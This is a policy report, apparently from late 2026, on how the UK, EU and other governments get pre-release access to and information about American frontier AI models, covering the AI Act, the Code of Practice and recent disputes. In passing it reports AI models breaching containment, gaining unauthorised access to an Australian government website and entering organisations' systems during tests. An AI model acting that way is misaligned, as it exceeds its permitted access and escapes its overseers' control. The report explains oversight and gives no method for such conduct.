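| The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | A reporter's reading of Politico's story |

We can be fairly confident that the request was made, since sources in two governments described it. Its link with Mythos 5.1 is plausible, but the evidence is weaker. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, while LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states as fact that the request led Anthropic to exclude British officials. The last claim in the table comes from Kelly (2026). His article, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with three models the companies had released on 22 September and counts Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second refusal within a month. Other accounts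 of Politico's story do not name these models.

The administration official told Politico that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Astra, unless American testers had finished with those models first. Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy. Both descriptions could be partly right if the United States had informally preferred to go first for months and the White House began to insist on it only in September.

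### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again give models to AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced the result in a speech the next day. He said the UK government had spent the previous few weeks working with the US government and the developers to "retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. The talks took place at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the UN General Assembly in New York. Narayan credited the King's meeting with helping to secure the breakthrough, according to Bloomberg's account, carried by NDTV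 Profit. The Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying.

When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He added that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest models. His caution about permanence was reasonable, because Britain had regained access by persuading the administration, and a later dispute could undo that. The announcement included no commitments to other allies.

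### Has access resumed?

AISI was testing at least one of the newest American models by 12 October. Narayan named Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says more generally that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of advanced AI models". The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the announcement did not name them all.

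Argon is poor evidence that the September restriction had ended, because the reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google may never have stopped giving models to AISI. Google's memorandum with Britain also contains a firmer promise of access than any other developer's. A test of an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic would be much better evidence.

Some trade papers went further than the minister. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that AISI had "resumed" testing and that Washington had previously blocked all testers outside the United States, whereas Politico's report was about the British institute. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, and Narayan avoided the question by using the word "retain".

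No public statement up to early December appears to confirm that AISI has received Mythos 5.1. On 4 December Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland wrote to the same Commons committee that the company valued its work with AISI on the safety and security of its models. The letter (White, 2026, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*) does not mention Mythos 5.1, but the omission means little because the committee had asked about something else. In October AISI and Anthropic also published reviews of the July incident with Mythos 5, so the two organisations were clearly still cooperating, though on an older model.

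The December letter also shows that a developer can withhold information without pressure from Washington. The committee had asked about redactions in a report by METR on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic refused to supply the unredacted text because the missing parts were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. It accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify.

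### Law, requests and contracts

An export order is the most powerful way to keep a model from an ally. It binds the company, takes effect almost immediately and can cover every foreigner. But it is public and disruptive. In June the controls hurt American customers too, and the administration lifted them within weeks.

An informal request mostly avoids that drawback. The September request became public only because officials talked to reporters. Without a published text, allies could not check which models it covered or when it would expire, and there was no licence for AISI to apply for. A company could refuse in principle, but refusing would not have been easy for Anthropic, which had just seen how quickly the government could take its products off the market. Minval Politika reports that the company was also valued at nearly $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public within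 weeks, so another shutdown would have come at a very bad time.

Contracts can restrict sharing even less visibly. A clause in a developer's agreement with CAISI could delay an ally's access without any further order if it gave the United States the first look or kept results confidential. No such clause is known to have decided any of the four episodes. But Anthropic's offer of wider early access in June shows how a dispute over export law can end in an agreement between the company and the government on terms that allies have no say in.

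All three methods work best before a model is released. To stop foreign governments from testing a model that is already on sale to the public, Washington would have to bring back something like the June ban and accept the harm to Americans.

### The American case and the allied reply

The administration says it goes first to make sure American systems are secure before partners receive a new model. This is somewhat reasonable, because a model that finds unknown software flaws endangers anyone who has not repaired them, and each additional user might misuse it or lose a password to a spy. A friendly government could also use such a model for its own espionage. The official who spoke to Politico also gave a simpler reason, that the companies are American.

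The risk of model theft is a weaker reason to exclude AISI, because the institute does not hold the model's weights. A stronger reason would be AISI's failure to control internet access in its July tests of Mythos 5. But American developers have made similar mistakes, so this is an argument for better controls at every testing body, including those in the United States.

Allied governments reply that the danger is shared. The British government said in September that the risks "do not stop at national borders". After the June ban, the European Commission called security a common problem and warned against measures that discriminate between partners. British and American hospitals run much of the same software, so if only American hospitals get early warning of a flaw, criminals can still use it against British ones. AISI also finds weaknesses in safeguards that American developers then repair,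 so delaying its tests can leave American users less safe too.

I find the allied reply more convincing as a case for giving access to a tester like AISI than for a general right of access. A short American head start would do allies little harm, and the administration has an obvious duty to protect its own networks first. But the September request, as reported, had no time limit. If the American review lasts until release day, an ally gets no pre-deployment test, even though nobody has formally refused one.

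Britain has little to bargain with in such a dispute. In June a peer asked the government to give AISI legal power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models in the UK, and the minister answered that existing regulators were best placed to handle the risks in their sectors. Such a law could keep a model off the British market, but it could not release an American company from an American export order. In his October speech Narayan called dependence on foreign technology a question of national security and democratic power. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. The dispute has also strengthened European calls for home-built models.

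### Incident reports to Washington

On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph's story, the administration's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. A Reuters report in the Straits Times presents this as a possible shift by a president who had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements. If developers comply, US officials will learn about failures that companies could otherwise keep to themselves.

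Whether allies benefit depends on what those officials share with them. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on one of the government's websites. The government would want OpenAI's logs on the model. A report filed in Washington would contain some of that information, but as far as is known, the announcement did not include a promise to share such reports with the affected country.

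## What must American providers tell the EU AI Office?

Unlike Australia, the EU can legally require developers to give it information about frontier AI. Its AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and the main duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The strictest duties apply to providers of systemic-risk models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, though the Commission is reviewing the figure.

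The Act states these duties in broad terms. Most of the dates and details come from the Code of Practice, which companies don't have to sign.

### Notification and documentation

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies can often tell in advance because they reserve computing power well before a large training run, according to the Act's recital 112 (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). The Commission may therefore receive the notification months before release, when the public doesn't yet know that the model exists. But the notification only has to include enough information to show that the model meets the threshold, so officials learn little from it about what the model can do.

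The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands. The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model and what the tests found. They have to hand it over only when the AI Office or a national authority asks. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test their models against attack and reduce the risks they find, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. They must protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The duty to send the AI Office a full report on each new model comes from the Code, not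 from these articles.

### The Model Report

The Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains ten commitments for providers of systemic-risk models. Signatories send the AI Office two main documents. The first, the Framework, describes how the company manages risk across all its models. It must include an estimate of when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built so far.

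The second is the Model Report, which must contain:

1. the model's design, training and capabilities, and how the company has used it, including to develop or oversee other models
2. how the company intends the model to behave, including the standing instructions it receives and the topics it should refuse
3. why the company considers the risks acceptable, what would undermine that judgement, and how it decided to go ahead
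4. all test results relevant to systemic risks, with the methods and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
5. the safeguards and their limitations
6. the kinds of attackers that the company's security should withstand, and the measures against them
7. how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how its future models may differ
8. available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification if no outsider tested the model
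9. developments that change the wider risks, such as a new training technique or a chain of thought that people find harder to read

A system card may cover many of the same subjects as a Model Report, but the developer decides how much to include. A signatory can't leave an unflattering result out of a Model Report if it bears on a systemic risk. Officials can use the random samples to check whether a score means what the company claims, and can ask for more samples. The sections on security and future models are probably the most valuable, because a government cannot learn much about either by testing a product. But the company writes most of the report, and the AI Office has to trust the company on anything the office doesn't check.

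The company must submit the report by the time it places the model on the EU market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still send an interim version without delay, covering the third and ninth items on the list. The AI Office may thus receive its first detailed account of a model on the day customers start using it, by which time Britain's AISI has often had weeks to test the model.

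A signatory must update the report when something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident or a jump in capability. If the company causes the change, for instance by upgrading the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the upgrade. It has five business days after approving the updated report internally to send it, so officials may read about an upgrade a few days after customers get it. For its most capable models on the market, a company must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model is no riskier than one already judged safe.

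Companies can redact the copy they send to the AI Office only where national security laws that apply to them require it. They can't redact trade secrets. For an American developer, these laws include American ones, so the US government could keep some findings from the AI Office by classifying them. An informal request like the one the White House reportedly made in September would not justify a redaction. But an official looking at a blacked-out paragraph may find it hard to tell whether the law required it.

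### Serious incidents

Signatories must send a first report on a serious incident within a period that depends on the harm.

| Harm to which the model contributed | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber security breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

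The period starts when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. The first report covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events and what the company has done about it. A full analysis of the causes can follow. The company must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

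A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would fall in the category with a five-day deadline, a third of the time California normally allows. However, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's own definition of a serious incident does not mention cyber security breaches. The definition covers death and serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. A company that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that it need not report an intrusion that exposed data but damaged nothing.

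### A worked example

Suppose an American company that has signed the Code learns on Monday 4 January 2027 that its first systemic-risk model will cross the threshold. It puts the model on sale in the EU on 1 March. On 10 June it discovers that the model was involved in a serious cyberattack, and it resolves the incident on 30 July. The table gives the date by which the AI Office should receive each document.

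| Date in 2027 | Document | Source of the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January | Notification that the model will cross the threshold | Act |
| 22 February | The Framework, which the company must approve by 15 February | Code |
| 1 March | Model Report, or an interim version | Code |
| 22 March | Full Model Report, if the company delivered an interim version | Code |
| 15 June | First incident report | Code |
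| 13 July | Update on the incident | Code |
| 1 September | Six-monthly update of the Model Report, unless an exception applies | Code |
| 28 September | Final incident report | Code |

Only the first deadline comes from the Act. The company might also have to update its Model Report well before September because of the attack in June. An established developer would already have sent its Framework for an earlier model. It would also probably know much sooner that a new model would cross the threshold, so its notification would come sooner.

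The Code generally requires signatories to use outside evaluators and considers 20 business days appropriate for most tests. In this example, the evaluators would need to start by about 1 February, so a private testing firm could know that the model was dangerous a month before the AI Office received any results.

### Requests, evaluations and fines

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation or any further information it needs to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*, and the Commission used it that month. The Commission must give a purpose and a deadline with each request, but the Act sets no standard response time.

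If the answers aren't sufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model under Article 92. It must first consult the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, specifies that the Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company turn off any logging that would record the tests. As written, the regulation allows deeper access than Britain's, which does not include weights and relies on the companies' promise to keep no logs.

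The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, refuses access to a model, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request. The maximum under Article 101 is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not itself an offence, but the Commission takes these commitments into account when it sets a fine.

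Before the Commission can fine the company, it must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice. The process may take years, by which time the model will be obsolete. In urgent cases, the Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is initial evidence of a breach that risks serious damage.

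These powers would be hardest to use if the US government forbade a company to cooperate. The Code's exception for national security laws applies to Model Reports, but Article 92 has no similar exception for access to a model. Under an export order like the one in June, an American developer might have to choose between a European fine and breaking American law, and it would almost certainly accept the fine.

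### Who signed the Code

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed all three. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that requires Model Reports. Meta had refused to sign any chapter. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

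The law applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the Code. A provider that hasn't signed must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", as must xAI for the two chapters it rejected. Meta would have to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model, test it, report serious incidents and answer requests. But it has not promised to send a Model Report by release day or to report a cyber breach within five days. The AI Office can ask Meta for most of the same information, but it has to know what to ask for, and Meta's answers may be hard to compare with other companies' reports.

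Signing the Code gives a company limited protection, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The main advantage of signing is that the company knows in advance what the regulator expects.

### Models that are not on sale in Europe

The Act's duties depend on a provider placing a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The supply can be free, and the definition sets no minimum number of customers, so giving a model to a single vetted bank in Frankfurt might be enough. Research, testing and development before that point fall outside the Act, except testing in real-world conditions.

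The dispute is about models that a company already uses internally. The Commission's 2024 guidance relied on recital 97 of the Act to say that a company also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes, but only if they aren't essential to a product or service for others, nobody's rights are affected, and the model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

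IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, puts more weight on the exclusion for research. It stresses that the Act regulates only models on the EU market and leaves out those that companies use for research, development or prototyping before they reach that market. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers an unreleased model that writes code for the company's researchers. But if Woodward and Rogoyski are right that regulators neglect internal use, a law that covers only models on the market will miss some of the riskiest cases.

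The Commission has the better argument when a company's staff in Dublin use a model every day to run a service for European customers, because that use is hard to describe as research. Its argument is much weaker if only employees in San Francisco use the model. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the Union, and a recital cannot extend that definition to use in California. Article 55 does mention risks from a model's development, and signatories promise to manage risks over the model's whole life, but both apply to companies as providers, a status that depends on placing a model on the market.

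A developer can therefore keep a model away from the AI Office, at least for a time, by withholding it from Europe. In April 2026 Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview but did not sell it to the public, so the Commission had to negotiate for access. Claude Mythos 5.1 may be different, because Anthropic sells the same model, with stronger safeguards, under the name Fable 5.1. For signatories, a "model" generally includes its most advanced versions and those with few or no safeguards. If Fable 5.1 is on the EU market, Anthropic's report on it should also cover the risks of Mythos 5.1, which Europeans can't buy.

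The Model Report also narrows the gap. Once a company sells any systemic-risk model in Europe, its report must describe how the company has used that model internally and how more advanced models may differ. The AI Office can therefore learn about an unreleased model from the report on its predecessor, but only in as much detail as the company considers "high-level".

### What member states can see

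A member state has no general right to read the AI Office's files. Signatories send their Model Reports only to the AI Office, and the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act apply to the reports. Officials must protect trade secrets, public and national security interests, and classified information, according to the European Commission's *Recital 167*. France or Germany could not simply pass a Model Report to its intelligence service or a domestic competitor such as Mistral.

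National authorities can also request a model's technical documentation directly from the provider, and they receive incident reports where appropriate. Through the Board, member states hear in advance when the AI Office plans to test a model, and they learn about fines afterwards. The original version of *Article 75* also let a national regulator ask the AI Office to obtain information about a model if the regulator needed it to finish investigating a high-risk AI system built on that model, such as one for sorting job applicants. The AI Office then had at most 30 days to supply whatever it considered relevant. The EU amended the article in July 2026, so a regulator would need to check the current wording before relying on that deadline.

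These rights are better suited to a regulator checking a product than to a security ministry preparing for attacks. The Act leaves national security to the member states. Their cyber agencies can still negotiate with developers directly, as Germany's did over Mythos Preview, but they can't use the AI Office's powers. Governments outside the EU can read only what becomes public. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, and signatories must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

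## What has the EU AI Office actually received?

The AI Office keeps companies' documents confidential, so outsiders have to rely on speeches, press briefings and parliamentary answers to work out what it has received. Until August 2026, the office depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. It has since sent formal requests to more than 30 companies, but there is no public sign that any EU body has tested an American model before its release.

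| What the EU is entitled to | What is publicly known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Notification of each systemic-risk model | No published count |
| Model Reports from companies that signed the Code | No published count |
| Reports of serious incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic briefed officials privately on the July incidents |
| Answers to requests for information | No published replies |
| Access to models for its own tests | OpenAI and Anthropic made offers before August; no confirmed test |

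The office may well hold more than this, because it can receive a document without announcing it.

### The year without enforcement

The main duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Companies send notifications and other required documents through EU SEND, a platform the Commission runs to keep them confidential and authentic. If the Code's signatories kept their promise to send Model Reports, the AI Office has reports on the main American releases since August 2025, including Fable 5.

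The Commission doesn't appear to have published how many reports or notifications it has received. It could probably publish those numbers without revealing trade secrets, since companies announce their releases anyway. A count for each company would show whether any signatory had skipped a report.

The best public evidence about this period is an official's complaint. In March 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information, even the summary of training data that the Act requires every provider to publish. Their hesitation doesn't show that Model Reports were missing, because a public summary of training data can help copyright holders sue a company, whereas a Model Report goes only to officials.

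The office asked politely during that year. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, remembers its approach as very cooperative. That probably encouraged some companies to talk to officials, but it also let others ignore them without consequence.

### The talks about Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the Commission could not order the company to hand over anything. By a press briefing in May, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about the model and still had no access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

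Anthropic may not have refused access. A Bloomberg journalist asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, whether the Commission had requested it, and he avoided the question. He said the exchanges were good but had not reached a stage where he could speculate about access. iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reports that the two sides had not yet discussed access. If so, the Commission is partly responsible for the delay.

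The talks continued in San Francisco in late May, and around 1 June Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. Pisonero Hernández notes in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that ENISA supports DG Connect, the Commission department for digital policy. ENISA's findings could therefore have reached the officials who supervise Anthropic. But ENISA helps to defend networks, so it would mainly want to know which software to repair, while the AI Office needs to know whether the developer manages its risks properly.

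On 1 July the Commission said that the access had not materialised. Washington's reported objections to sharing the model may have caused some of the delay. The June export order is a weaker explanation because it did not cover Mythos Preview. No public statement since 1 July appears to confirm that ENISA or the AI Office has used any version of Mythos.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, called the Commission's response to advanced models "immediate". In the same remarks, on its action plan on cyber security and AI, she cited its contacts with member states, AI providers and industry. The Commission did open talks quickly, but Britain's AISI published its own test results for Mythos Preview while the EU was still negotiating.

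The Commission has had other options since the summer. Officials could use Fable 5, the public model of the same class, with its safeguards on. Since 2 August the Commission has also been able to order a company to give the Commission's testers access to a model on the EU market. It doesn't appear to have announced any such order.

### OpenAI's offer

In May, OpenAI approached the Commission and offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, its model for cyber security work. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who heads the company's "OpenAI for Countries" programme, explained the offer in a letter to the Commission and member states. Under what he called the OpenAI EU Cyber Action Plan, the company would work with policymakers, institutions and businesses and give trusted users defensive tools.

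The Commission welcomed the offer before deciding who would use the model. Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and DG Connect, including its cyber security directorate, as possible recipients. When Politico asked how the EU would keep the model out of the wrong hands, he said only that the Commission would take the necessary precautions. Talks were due to continue that week, but there seems to be no later public account of which body received the model or whether anyone used it.

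Even if officials used the model OpenAI offered, they may have learned less than AISI does from its tests. A defender's tool helps an agency find weaknesses in European networks. Public accounts of the offer don't mention tests with the safeguards off, details of how the safeguards work, or models still in development. OpenAI also chose which model to offer, and it wanted European businesses to adopt the same kind of tools.

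OpenAI had reason to seek good relations in Brussels. About a month earlier, the Commission had said that ChatGPT should count as a large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which would place further obligations on the company. The offer may still have been sincere, but OpenAI could have withdrawn it at any time, just as Anthropic could decline to make one.

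### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal guide on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which can't be right because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. Mätzler's date is more reliable, since his firm works for the kind of companies that received the requests.

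According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and the copyright questions to about twenty. The "more than 30" in many reports is therefore the approximate total for both sets of questions. Mondaq applies that figure to the copyright questions alone, which doesn't fit her numbers.

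The Commission at first kept the companies' names to itself. Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

The copyright set went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the office's informal talks about compliance. Their answers may matter a great deal to publishers and musicians, but a security ministry won't learn much from them about what the newest models can do.

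The safety set is much more relevant to frontier information. It covers how companies secure their models, use outside evaluators, and monitor models once customers have them. On security, Virkkunen said in a speech on 9 October that the AI Office had asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The office also sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

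OpenAI had already answered a similar question in its 2025 Hiroshima report, which the OECD did not check. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, which should make replies to it more careful. They may also be more guarded, because lawyers will read every sentence.

Neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have published any replies. Replies are confidential, so this is weak evidence about whether the companies answered. The compliance firm Nemko points out that a request for information is not a public finding about a company.

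### Does a "simple" request oblige a company to answer?

The AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". Under the AI Act, "simple" can mean that the recipient is free not to reply. According to Mondaq, this is the rule when the AI Office asks about an AI system under its sole supervision, such as a chatbot whose developer also made the underlying model. If the company does reply, the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer.

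Requests about the models themselves come under Article 91, and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. So the August requests almost certainly obliged the recipients to answer. Mondaq got the date and the numbers wrong, but it agrees with the Commission on this point. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that once the AI Office had its full powers, "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory". A company might still try to argue from the letter's title that it didn't have to answer, which the office could have prevented by choosing a different title.

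### What the companies volunteered about July

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the break-ins of July 2026 before the incidents became public, Commission officials said on 31 July, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not compel the companies to share information until enforcement began two days later. Anthropic had announced, days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during cyber security tests. The officials expected more information and left open whether they would follow up formally.

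Voluntary contact therefore gave the Commission some advance notice, though how much isn't public. Both companies also handed over documents. Constantin, relaying Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) without independent verification, says the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

The Commission hasn't explained in public what was missing, but its questions give some indication. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about:

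- every instance in which a model had breached containment
- whether any of these incidents had affected the EU
- what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices

The request for every instance suggests that officials didn't want to rely on the cases they already knew. They had good reason, since the intrusion into an Australian government website became public only in September. By 9 October, Virkkunen could list losses of control at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

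The AI Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, contributed some of the questions in the requests about the incidents. It did so after a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October about loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that helps to improve itself. Punto Informatico also credits the panel's advice for the questions on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but those match the August requests, which were sent before the meeting.

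The Act's exclusion for testing may give OpenAI and Anthropic a legal argument for disclosing less. A Commission official accepted that the Act does not apply during testing, but said it does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. This reads the Act broadly, since an escape is hard to describe as placing a model on the market. If a court rejected that reading, a company might refuse to answer questions about an escaped test model and challenge any fine.

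The Commission can justify many of the same questions with a safer argument. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell systemic-risk models in Europe, so the office can ask whether the July failures also affect those products. That would cover test environments, monitoring systems and security staff that the products share with experiments in San Francisco, though not every experiment there.

### Information from employees and customers

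The AI Office has also opened two channels for reports about developers that don't go through the developers' lawyers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure tool that people who work with AI providers can use to report possible violations. A separate channel lets companies that build products on someone else's model complain about its developer.

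An employee could tell the office about an unreleased model or an incident that the company hadn't disclosed. A customer could show that a model's documentation was wrong, and a well-supported complaint can lead to a formal request for information, according to Mondaq. But European law may not protect American employees in the United States who report to a European regulator. The Commission doesn't appear to have published how many reports it has received.

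### Who can judge the answers?

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in the spring of 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's answer to Parliament. She said most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security. The unit had about four people for each of the roughly ten companies that received the safety questions. Its staff may have to judge a company's tests for biological weapons, its network security and its claims about a model's behaviour, as well as write guidance for the rest of the industry.

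The total had apparently not grown much by the autumn. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a late-September New York Times analysis that put the safety unit at about 40 people and described the technical knowledge needed for enforcement as still being developed. The think tank Pour Demain found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That target is a judgement, and is roughly four times the size of the present safety unit.

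Britain's AISI was already testing models when its technical staff was smaller than this unit, so forty people can do useful work. But AISI's staff can spend most of their time on tests and research, while the AI Office also has to build cases that would hold up in court.

By the end of July, the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist known for his work on verifying and controlling AI systems, as lead scientific adviser to support its work on testing models. One adviser can improve the office's questions and spot a weak method, but can't run a series of month-long evaluations.

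The scientific panel could help with more of this work. The Commission appointed it on 1 June, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and its members include Yoshua Bengio. The Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and says most members work in academia. Members have signed confidentiality declarations, which should make it easier for the office to show them company documents. But they first met in person on 23 November, when they were still defining their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. They serve in a personal capacity for two years, and few will be available whenever a company releases a model.

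The Commission can hire outside evaluators to do the testing. Its July regulation lets it choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must consider any contracts they have had with a provider in at least the previous twelve months. This protects their independence, but testers such as METR and Apollo gained much of their experience by working with the developers. Such contracts don't automatically exclude a tester, though a developer can object if it believes an evaluator isn't independent or secure enough.

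The standards for evaluators were also late. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. The workshop was provisionally scheduled for 15 July, less than three weeks before enforcement began. It concerned evaluators whom developers hire under the Code, but the Commission needs to answer similar questions before it can trust its own contractors.

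Security may slow the work further. A tester that holds a model's weights or a version without safeguards becomes a target for thieves, so the office needs a secure place to run these models. The Commission plans to set up secure test environments, but until they are ready, the office may have to run sensitive tests on a developer's servers or limit what it asks for. Even AISI, an experienced institute, had security failures in July.

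### Power or expertise?

In the spring of 2026, a lack of legal power seriously limited the Commission, which could not make Anthropic hand over Mythos Preview or set a deadline. Britain's AISI had no such power either, but it tested the model in April. It had an older relationship with the company, skilled testers, and access to national security knowledge that developers wanted. A stronger technical team might have helped the EU get access earlier, though perhaps not as easily as Britain did, because developers have more reason to be careful with the AI Office, which can punish them for what it finds.

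Since August, I think expertise has been the tighter limit for models on sale in Europe. The Commission's new powers extend to a model's weights, but it has few people who could use such access quickly. Virkkunen has acknowledged that the models are now so advanced that assessing them takes a very high level of expertise and enough time. She also suggested that some developers' warnings about catastrophic AI could be marketing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A regulator with its own test results could judge more confidently which warnings are justified.

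For models that a company uses only in the United States, the law still limits the EU AI Office more than staffing does, and more testers in Brussels would not change that.

Political hesitation may matter as much as either. The New York Times analysis reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up regulation, because of the possible economic and geopolitical damage. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from her party group, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted, though his criticism was somewhat early, since the AI Office had gained its powers only weeks before. Even if the Commission eventually has enough testers and a clear legal right to examine a model, it could still decide that the dispute would be too damaging.

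## How do Japan, India, Australia and other governments find out?

Most governments outside the EU could not start such a dispute, because they have little or no legal power to demand information from an American developer. Japan, India and Australia rely mainly on memoranda, requests to Washington and what the companies decide to tell them.

### Japan

Japan has had an AI safety institute since February 2024. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The institute develops methods and guidance for testing AI, but it can't order a company to do anything. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic.

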